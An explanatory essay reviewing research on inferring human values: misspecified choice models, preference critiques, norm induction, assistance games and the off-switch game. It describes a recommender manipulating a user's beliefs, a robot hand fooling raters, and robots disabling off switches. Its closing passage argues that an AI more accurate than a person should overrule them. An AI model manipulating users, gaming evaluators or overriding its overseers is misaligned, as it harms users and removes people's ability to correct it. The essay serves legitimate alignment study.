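Inferring what people value from their behavior requires the right model of how they choose. When Chan and colleagues had the observer model biased people as softmax choosers, its inferences could be worse than its prior, so an AI would have done better without observing them. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see far enough to notice a larger one. An observer that models them as a softmax chooser concludes that the larger reward isn't worth much more to them.

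More encouragingly, the observer often needed only roughly the right model. In many cases, it did better by assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength than by assuming softmax choice. The same was true when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a steep discount factor and a fixed planning horizon. But each simulated person had only one bias, taken from a known list, while real people have several at once, including some that nobody has described yet.

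A simpler repair is to keep the softmax rule and estimate α, which many researchers set to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating α does much more harm than underestimating it. In the café example, one mistaken visit to B divides the odds of the true hypothesis by 2.7 if the observer assumes α = 1, and by 148 if it assumes α = 5. An observer who assumes too low a value learns more slowly than necessary, but a few mistakes don't make it as confident in the wrong answer.

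Ghosal and colleagues estimated α by giving people a known goal first. In simulations, each person answered five questions about each of four known reward functions. The observer found the α that best fitted those answers, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five more answers. When people were very noisy, this worked much better than assuming α = 1 and about as well as knowing the true value. It also helped with systematic biases that the softmax rule doesn't describe, both in simulation and in a study with real users. The estimate can also change which kind of question is worth asking, because demonstrations reveal more than comparisons between two options unless people are very unreliable, in which case comparisons reveal more.

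This would limit the damage in the case of the diner with the habit if she also picked the worse option 70% of the time in the calibration questions. The best estimate of α, which can't be negative, would then be zero, so the observer would ignore her visits and stay at 50% instead of falling to two in a billion. However, a habit about two particular cafés probably wouldn't show up in a calibration game about something else. She would look reliable in that game, and the observer would trust her visits to B even more.

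### Small errors in the model

The observer's model is far off about the diner's habit, since it gives a 27% chance to something she does 70% of the time. Researchers may be able to get the model nearly right, and then it matters a great deal whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this. Both concern an observer who picks the single reward function that best fits the data, instead of computing a posterior.

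The discouraging theorem covers any task with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. However small the error allowed in the model, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that limit in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data. If the data show a driver turning the wheel by 12.3 degrees, they invent a driver who is unusually likely to turn it by 12.3 degrees, but not by 12.2 or 12.4. This spike in probability is so narrow that the invented driver is almost the same as the one in the model, but the observer's only evidence is the action at the spike.

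Real people are unlikely to have quirks that coincide with the data like this. The encouraging theorem rules such quirks out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something goes up, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

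average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between the person and the model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

How useful the limit is depends on the numbers. Hong and colleagues also work out how far the model can be off when a person is wrong about how the world works. The KL divergence is then at most

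2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor and Δ is the size of the person's error about the chances of different outcomes. With two actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 40,000 times Δ. An error of one part in a thousand gives a limit of 40, which is too loose to reassure anyone. The true error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

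In experiments the errors did stay small. Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They also recorded ten people playing the game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled pilots could easily be wrong about where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gradually changed the observer's model from a near-perfect pilot to that imitation. The estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. This is good evidence that gradually improving a model of a person can give a better estimate of what that person wants. But the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the pad's position, and most human values are more complex.

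Skalse and Abate were more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate if the observer sees a person's full policy. A model of perfect choice tolerates none. The softmax model does better:

| What the softmax observer gets wrong | What the observer is still sure to learn |
|---|---|
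| The value of α | How the person ranks all policies |
| The pattern of errors, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Which policies are best |
| The discount factor | Neither |
| The chances of different outcomes | Neither |

The first row differs from what Ghosal and colleagues found because the amount of data is different. An observer who has the full policy but assumes the wrong α gets the scale of the rewards wrong but keeps their order. When the observer has only five answers, one mistake can make it overconfident. The second row shows that the diner with the habit is unusual because she takes the worse option most often, which can mislead any softmax observer.

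Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that even small errors of the kind in the last two rows can lead the observer to infer very wrong rewards. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the observer is wrong by any amount about the discount factor or the probabilities of different outcomes, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

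The refundable deposit from the last section shows how a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose the observer assumes that a person's discount factor is 0.90, when it is really 0.91. Take any reward function that fits her behaviour, and add 900 for entering the park and subtract 1,000 for leaving it a step later. At 0.90 the changes cancel, because 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, so the observer can't tell the two reward functions apart. At 0.91 the subtraction is worth 910 on entry, so the visit loses 10 units overall. An AI that learned the altered reward function and then planned with her real discount factor would keep her out of a park she enjoys. However close the two discount factors are, a larger deposit increases the loss without limit.

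But a Bayesian with a sensible prior would give very little weight to a reward function in which someone gains 900 units from entering a park and loses 1,000 on leaving. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as a worst case, in which one strange counterexample is enough to remove the guarantee. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards might help, as long as the true one is still included. So their theorems show that protection from small errors has to come from the prior, because the data can't provide it. The worst-case standard is also hard for other methods to meet. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* concludes that worst-case safety guarantees are impossible in many reasonable settings for reward learning in general.

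Skalse and Abate also objected to how Hong and colleagues measured error, as the distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. On that measure, doubling every reward counts as a large error although it changes no decision, and two people with weak but opposite preferences count as almost the same. Skalse and Abate's own measure can exaggerate small differences. A diner who prefers restaurant A to restaurant B by 0.01 units goes to A 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers B by 0.01 goes to A 49.75% of the time. Their measure puts these two diners at the greatest possible distance, 1, although mistaking one for the other would leave the diner almost no worse off. For an AI that helps people, the useful measure would be how much worse off they end up in the situations where it will act, and neither team could calculate that without knowing the situations.

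### Mistaken beliefs that look like preferences

Steinhardt and Evans's second kind of error, about what a person knows, also arises when people judge an AI's behaviour. In a 2017 experiment, an AI was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, and people rated videos of its attempts. Sometimes they approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed from the camera's angle to be holding the ball. The AI was therefore learning to look as if it had grasped the ball.

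Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the person thought had happened. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand is holding the ball". Each feature has a value to the person, and the person's score for a video is

score = Σ (how strongly they believe the feature is present) × (value of the feature)

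The true value of the AI's behaviour is the same sum, computed from the features that were actually present. If the AI's designers know what people believe about each video, they can solve for the values of the features and then work out the true value of any behaviour.

Suppose someone gives the misleading video 10 points. A learner that uses only what really happened, a hand near a ball, infers that being near the ball is worth 10. A learner with a model of the person's beliefs can infer only that "near" and "holding" are together worth 10. The person then gives 0 to a second video, filmed from the side, that clearly shows a hand near the ball but not holding it. Now the learner can infer that being near is worth 0 and holding is worth 10. If every video came from the first angle, it could never separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if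 people's beliefs across all the videos cover the combinations of features that can occur.

Nobody has a list of the features that people think in, so Lang and Forré also ask how much a model of beliefs can leave out. They show that a model can replace the true one if it can represent every set of values and scores that the true model allows, and if the evidence is still enough to determine the answer. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain something close to human concepts. So far this is a proposal with toy examples. It also assumes that people can give exact scores, which would be hard for someone watching a robot hand.

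Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that mistaken beliefs influence feedback in this way. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomized trial with 211 people, using a navigation task in a grid world. They first gave participants an understanding of how the world worked, then changed that understanding with written instructions. They collected three kinds of feedback: choices between two routes, corrections to a route, and decisions to switch the agent off. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate cause, to test whether the instructions changed the feedback by changing participants' beliefs. They found that this happened for all three kinds of feedback, whatever the grid looked like.

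For example, a participant who has read that the agent slips on blue squares, when it doesn't, might switch it off whenever it heads for one. A learner that assumes she knows how the world works will infer that she dislikes blue squares, and will keep avoiding them for her even where there is no danger of slipping. Her mistake is an error about the chances of different outcomes, the last row of Skalse and Abate's table.

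The trial is strong evidence that beliefs affect feedback, because participants were randomly assigned their instructions. It is weaker evidence of how wrong the learned rewards would be in practice, since a few sentences about a grid may change people's beliefs more cleanly than anything in ordinary life. The researchers also knew what they had told each participant, whereas an AI that learns from ordinary users would have to infer their beliefs from the same feedback it uses to infer their preferences.

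## Whether preferences are the right thing to infer

Suppose an observer had an accurate model of someone's errors and beliefs, and inferred their preferences exactly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that those preferences would still be the wrong target for an AI. This is another criticism from within, since Tan Zhi-Xuan also led the work on inferring the goals of people who replan and fail. The paper is about four views that often go together:

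- People's behaviour is well described as roughly maximizing a utility function.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should hold AI to that standard.
- An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes this "preferentist" approach as the dominant technical paradigm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues briefly review many arguments against it and present none as decisive. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality.

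### The reasons behind a preference

A preference is only a ranking of two options. Two diners may both choose lentils over lamb every night, one to spare animals and the other to protect her heart. If the café adds lean venison to the menu, the second diner may order it and the first won't, but no one could predict this difference from their rankings alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons, and that these reasons involve concepts such as health, beauty and honesty, which both describe and evaluate things.

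An observer could include the reasons in the reward function, with one weight for harm to animals and another for health, and infer the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see considerable merit in this approach. But they point out that nobody can directly observe a quality like helpfulness, because judging whether an act helped someone requires working out what that person was trying to do. They are right, but Ullman and colleagues included this calculation in a reward function in their study of helpers and hinderers. The argument is therefore a much better reason to put more into reward functions than to give them up.

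Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each concept that matters to them, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then chooses. The main difference from a weighted sum is that people sometimes can't weigh the evaluations against each other. An observer could use Bayes's rule to infer from a person's choice how they evaluated and weighed the options, though the paper reports no experiments with the model.

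### Options that nobody can rank

The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had a student who was torn between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. He found neither option better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses a standard test to show that he didn't find them equally good either. Suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. If the options had been equally good, this would make fighting the better option, but he is still torn. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

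No utility function can represent the student's preferences. It would have to give each option a number, and if the numbers were equal, any improvement to one option would break the tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences have gaps like this.

These gaps in a person's preferences also mislead an observer. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a learner, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An observer that assumes softmax choice and sees an even split will conclude that the options are about equally good. An AI acting for her would then choose between them on the basis of a trivial advantage.

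One objection to the argument is that one option is better but the student can't tell which, so ordinary uncertainty about his utility function is enough. Wang and most philosophers who work on the subject disagree, because the choice would stay hard even if the student could foresee every consequence.

Another response is to give up the single ranking. A common technique, which *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes, is to keep every option that no other option beats on every criterion. But this keeps too many options. As Wang points out, it gives no way to choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

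Wang suggests giving an AI several reward models with slightly different weights, and having it treat one option as better only if every model ranks it higher. Suppose a traveller is choosing between Lisbon, which is better by 2 units on cost, and Barcelona, which is better by 2 units on architecture. She thinks it reasonable to give cost 60% of the weight and architecture 40%, and just as reasonable to do the reverse. Lisbon wins by 1.2 to 0.8 under the first weighting, and Barcelona wins by the same margin under the second. If Lisbon's advantage rises to 2.2 units, each city still wins under one weighting, as the test for incommensurability requires. Above 3 units, Lisbon wins under both.

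A Bayesian could start with the same two reward functions and give each a probability of 50%. But expected utility averages them, so the cities tie at 1.0, and raising Lisbon to 2.2 units puts it ahead by 1.1 to 1.0. Incommensurability is therefore mainly an objection to averaging over reward functions. A Bayesian could still try to infer which weightings a person finds reasonable, but this would be hard. Someone who goes to Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over, and her choice looks the same in all three cases. Wang's proposal is also purely conceptual so far.

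### Why an agent might not need a utility function

The traditional reason for insisting on a utility function is that a trader could exploit anyone who lacks one. Suppose the traveller has a ticket to Lisbon, and a trader offers to swap it for one to Barcelona. She doesn't prefer Lisbon to Barcelona, so she may accept. The trader then offers to swap the Barcelona ticket for one to Lisbon with a worse seat, and she may accept again, which would leave her with a worse ticket than the one she started with.

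Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with the philosopher Elliott Thornley's rule that an agent should never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. The traveller gave up a better ticket to Lisbon, so she refuses the worse one, and she can do this without ranking the two cities.

The rule makes the traveller's choices depend on the past. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who gives the most extensive version of the exploitation argument, holds that a rational agent should consider only the options still ahead. Someone who accepts that principle can reject Thornley's rule. But the threat of exploitation doesn't support the principle, because this trader gains nothing from a traveller who remembers what she gave up.

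Two further objections don't depend on who is right about this. Many utility functions would take an impractical amount of computation to maximize exactly, so even a very capable AI might not do it. Consistency also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, since a person could be perfectly consistent in preferring cruelty.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI meet the standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them and won't harm others on their behalf. The researchers argue that AI companies already do something like this, since people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether they are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally like them.

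For an AI that affects many people, the main argument on the other side is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person's preferences fit a utility function, the AI's do too, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ to Uₙ are the people's utility functions and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights. The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs, and it doesn't determine the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences are complete enough to fit utility functions. They also think that no developer with a realistic chance of building such an AI would have an incentive to make it serve everyone impartially. They want the people affected to negotiate standards instead. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have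 a veto.

Norms can conflict too, as Wang objects. A good assistant respects a smoker's choices and cares about his health, but its role doesn't determine how much weight to give each. *The Specification Trap* makes the same objection to written principles, since the AI still has to decide which takes priority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect some conflicts to remain, and would have the assistant leave hard choices to the user. An assistant planning a holiday can do this, but a self-driving car has no time to ask.

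An assistant guided by norms still needs to infer preferences, because it can't help someone without knowing what help they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, and suggest using structured models of human decision-making to estimate each user's goals. In their view, inferred preferences are information the assistant uses to do its job, not a target for it to maximize.

### Preferences that the AI can change

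An AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences could also succeed by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a decision process in which the person's reward function can change and the AI's actions affect how it changes.

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can either leave a man named Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. If it then leaves him alone, he stops believing them. Bob rates the system's actions differently depending on whether he believes the theories.

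| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out normal and the system acts ten times. Its best policy depends on which Bob's ratings count.

| Whose ratings count | Total if it always leaves him alone | Total if it always shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 800 |
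| Bob's at the start, for all ten actions | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the end, for all ten actions | 100 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the system loses 100 on its first action and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Under this rule, converting Bob gives a positive total whenever the system will act at least three times. Carroll and colleagues think recommenders that maximize clicks over time come closest to this rule. Using Bob's initial ratings instead protects him here, but if he had started as a believer, it would make the system pull him back whenever he began to doubt.

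Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably help either. Clickbait, for example, gets a good rating now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that ignores the future is the most likely to recommend it.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which the system acts only in ways that every version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. The normal Bob rates any exposure to conspiracy theories below doing nothing, so the system has to leave him alone forever. That seems right for Bob, but the paper has a second example with the same numbers, in which an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired. Once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired again.

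Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and to leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the ratings can do both, because the ratings are the same in both cases. Better inference wouldn't help, since Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every version of each person's reward function. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

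An obvious objection is that the example leaves out whether each person asked for the change. Diana may have signed up for a trainer, while Bob never asked anyone to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues agree that it may help to represent people's preferences about how their own preferences change. An AI could try to infer those as well, but they can also change, and once Bob believes, he may be grateful for his conversion.

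### Learning norms with Bayes's rule

If norms are part of what an AI should align with, it can try to infer them from behaviour. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that assume everyone around them follows the same unknown rules while pursuing their own interests. The agents infer those rules from behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain.

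Suppose people walk past an apple on a neighbour's land. Taking it would be worth 1 unit more to them than walking on, so with α = 1 they would walk on only 27% of the time. If a norm forbade taking it, and breaking the norm made taking it worth 3 units less, they would walk on 88% of the time. Each person who walks on multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 3.3. A learner that starts with a 1% probability that the norm exists passes 95% after seven such observations, even if they come from seven different people. Being able to combine observations of different people is an advantage over learning preferences, which differ from person to person. But the learner needs to know how much people want apples, since people who didn't care for them would also walk on.

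Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world where agents eat apples, own land and have to keep a river clean. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, cleaners had to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted, and farmers had to pay them in apples. A fourth agent watched and considered 68 possible norms, updating the probability of each separately. After 300 steps it had accepted 83% of the real norms, while earlier methods that learn by trial and error need millions of steps.

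However, only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For instance, it inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty and so nobody ever broke this rule. It also gave the farmers' duty to pay a probability of only about 40%, probably because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. An AI with these faults would avoid some permitted actions and neglect some of its duties.

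In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. When three agents started with no norms, they converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose. This limits what norm induction can contribute to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' programme. They want AI to follow rules that people would agree to on fair terms, but norm induction can only find the rules that people already follow, some of which are pointless or oppressive.

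### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx still wants an AI to infer preferences, but he also wants it to learn how they depend on each other. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never met the French president's cousin, but he is confident that the man doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the man presumably wants to stay healthy.

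The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x that o affects

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the probability of x, according to the person's own beliefs, multiplied by how much better x is for them than its absence.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. To add some numbers, suppose flu is 50 units worse for her than no flu, and she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 units to her. An observer can also reason from her choice to her preferences. If the injection causes her 2 units of discomfort and she is choosing well, she must think flu is at least 2/0.06 ≈ 33 units bad. The observer can then predict that she will avoid a colleague with flu, which it has never seen her do.

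Standard inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. An AI that made this mistake could keep booking injections for her after she became immune.

The method depends heavily on what Miriam believes. If she thought the vaccine lowered her risk by only one percentage point, her choice to get it would imply that flu was at least 200 units bad. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because he falsely believes it is harmless. The method seems most reliable for things like scorpions and catastrophes, which threaten almost everything people care about. It is less useful when an outcome serves some of a person's basic values but conflicts with others.

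De Font-Reaulx disagrees with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues about whether people can compare any two options. He cites evidence from neuroscience that people's brains compute expected value in a common currency, which would make all options comparable. But that evidence is about how people arrive at choices. Sartre's student had to choose, and a brain process that settled his choice wouldn't show that he judged the chosen option better.

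### Whether a reward function can express norms and roles

Defenders of reward functions can reply that a rich enough one can represent all of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by David Silver and others, who argue that an agent can treat any task it can accomplish as maximizing reward. For example, the modeller can make reward depend on promises. If a diner has promised to meet a friend at café B, going to café A is wrong, even though the café and its food haven't changed. The modeller can add "has promised to go to B" to the description of the state, and subtract reward for going to A in that state.

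Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write norms into a reward function in much the same way:

reward with norms = ordinary reward − the sum over norms of P(norm) × cost of breaking it × (1 if the action breaks it, otherwise 0)

Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that any rule for scoring a complete history of what the AI did and how the person changed can be turned into a reward function with exactly the same best policies. The state records everything that has happened so far, and the AI receives no reward until the end, when its reward is the score. A role such as "good assistant" therefore fits into a reward function, provided that somebody can score how well the AI performed it.

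This answers the complaint that reward functions can't express norms and roles, but it doesn't settle which rule to choose, since one such reward function forbids converting Bob and another encourages it. A single reward function still ranks the two options facing Sartre's student, so representing his choice would take a set of them, like Wang's.

The extra freedom also makes learning harder. Reward functions over whole histories include the artificial one from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which fits any behaviour. Norms and links between values are useful to a Bayesian partly because they restrict this freedom. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner could make progress in 300 steps because it was choosing among 68 short rules that its designers had written.

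## Acting while uncertain about what people want

An AI that uses Bayes's rule to infer preferences or norms gets a list of hypotheses and their probabilities, but it still has to decide what to do. Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, hoped that uncertainty would make the AI behave well. An AI that isn't sure what people want has a reason to ask them, and to let them stop it when it gets things wrong.

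### A game with one reward function

A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could infer that coffee is rewarding, but it would be no help if it then wanted coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this point in 2016 when they introduced the assistance game. In this game the robot's goal is always to maximize the person's reward, and only its beliefs about that reward change. Formally, the game is a Markov decision process with a set of states S, a discount factor and two players, who each have their own actions. It also has:

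- Θ, the possible values of θ, which describes what the person wants
- R, the reward that both players get, which depends on the state, both actions and θ
- P₀, the probability of each starting state and θ, which both players know

θ is drawn at random at the start, and only the person sees it. On each turn, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot uses Bayes's rule to learn about θ from the person's actions, as the café observer did, but the person now knows the robot is watching and has a reason to teach it. In an example from the paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

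Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. But the robot would then infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it can misread someone who is trying to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated demonstrations for 500 random reward functions and found that the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. But the best joint strategy requires the person and the robot to agree in advance on what each action will mean, which real people and robots can't do perfectly. *Corrigible Assistance in One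 Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should infer from one action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

Games in which each player knows something the other doesn't are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. On each turn the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is low and one of each if it is near 0.5". The coordinator then faces a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a state and a θ. An optimal robot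 therefore only has to track the current state and its posterior over θ.

Even then, with three actions for the person and 20 possible values of θ, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules to search through for a single turn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this search by using the fact that the person already has full information. Its method reduced the computation by an exponential factor and could also handle people who aren't perfectly rational.

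### A written objective as a clue

Designers usually do write a reward function, even if it is the wrong one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat it as evidence of what the designer meant. They assumed that the designer has some training environment in mind and tends to write a reward that works well there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(α · expected true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

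Here α is the designer's reliability, as in the softmax rule.

In their example, a robot has to reach a target, and its designer prefers that it take dirt paths rather than cross grass. The training map has no lava, so the reward she writes doesn't mention it. Suppose the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 to her. The written reward would have worked equally well in training in all three cases, so it is no evidence about lava, and the posterior is the same as the prior. But the penalty for grass would have worked badly in training if she had wanted the robot to cross grass, so it is evidence that she wants the robot to keep off.

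Uncertainty about the reward for lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves 2 units, and under the robot's posterior lava is worth zero on average but −10 at worst. The shortcut is worth 2 in expectation, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot judge each step by the worst case among reward functions drawn from the posterior. The shortcut is then worth 2 − 10 = −8, and the robot goes round. The caution comes from the decision rule as much as from the inference, and later work on pessimistic agents develops this idea.

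In simulated worlds where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot avoided lava better than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when the written reward relied on software that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, which could label lava as a target.

The worst-case rule would also keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the posterior well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up the idea.

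### Why an uncertain AI would keep its off switch

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. Their robot is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can:

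- act without giving her the chance to stop it, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by telling her what it plans to do and letting her decide whether to switch it off

If she decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is then worth max(U, 0), whatever U turns out to be. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same is true of the averages:

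E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do without her. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, the left side is strictly larger.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore gains 4 by deferring, even though nobody programmed it to value being switched off.

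The argument depends on her decision being informative. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever way U turns out. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is better than acting only while e is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1 and the robot should act. It would have the same reason to protect its switch against lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer him an off switch.

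They also worked out the case in which the person follows the softmax rule and the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the probability that she allows the action increases with U. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. More uncertainty therefore makes the robot more willing to defer, provided her decisions follow what is good for her.

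The softmax rule favors the argument because it makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. With α = 0.5, a person facing a gain or loss of 10 would choose wrongly only about once in 150 times. But an AI's most consequential plans may also be the hardest to judge, in which case people's error rate could rise with the stakes.

### When the AI thinks it knows better

Uncertainty tends to shrink as an AI learns. In the example above, let p be the probability that the action is good. When p is above one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so the AI defers only if e is below 1 − p, meaning that it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

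| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | The AI defers only if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

This is the problem of fully updated deference, which Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised as an objection to the Berkeley group's plans. An AI that treats people as a source of information about its goal no longer needs them once it has the information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the robot has other ways to learn about U, it may have an incentive to disable the switch even before it has the information, then learn what it needs and decide for itself.

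The natural reply is that an AI should overrule a person if the AI is right 95% of the time and the person is right 90% of the time. By the person's own standards, acting is worth 9 and deferring only 8.5. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, fully updated deference does no harm, because the AI stops deferring only when deferring would make people worse off.

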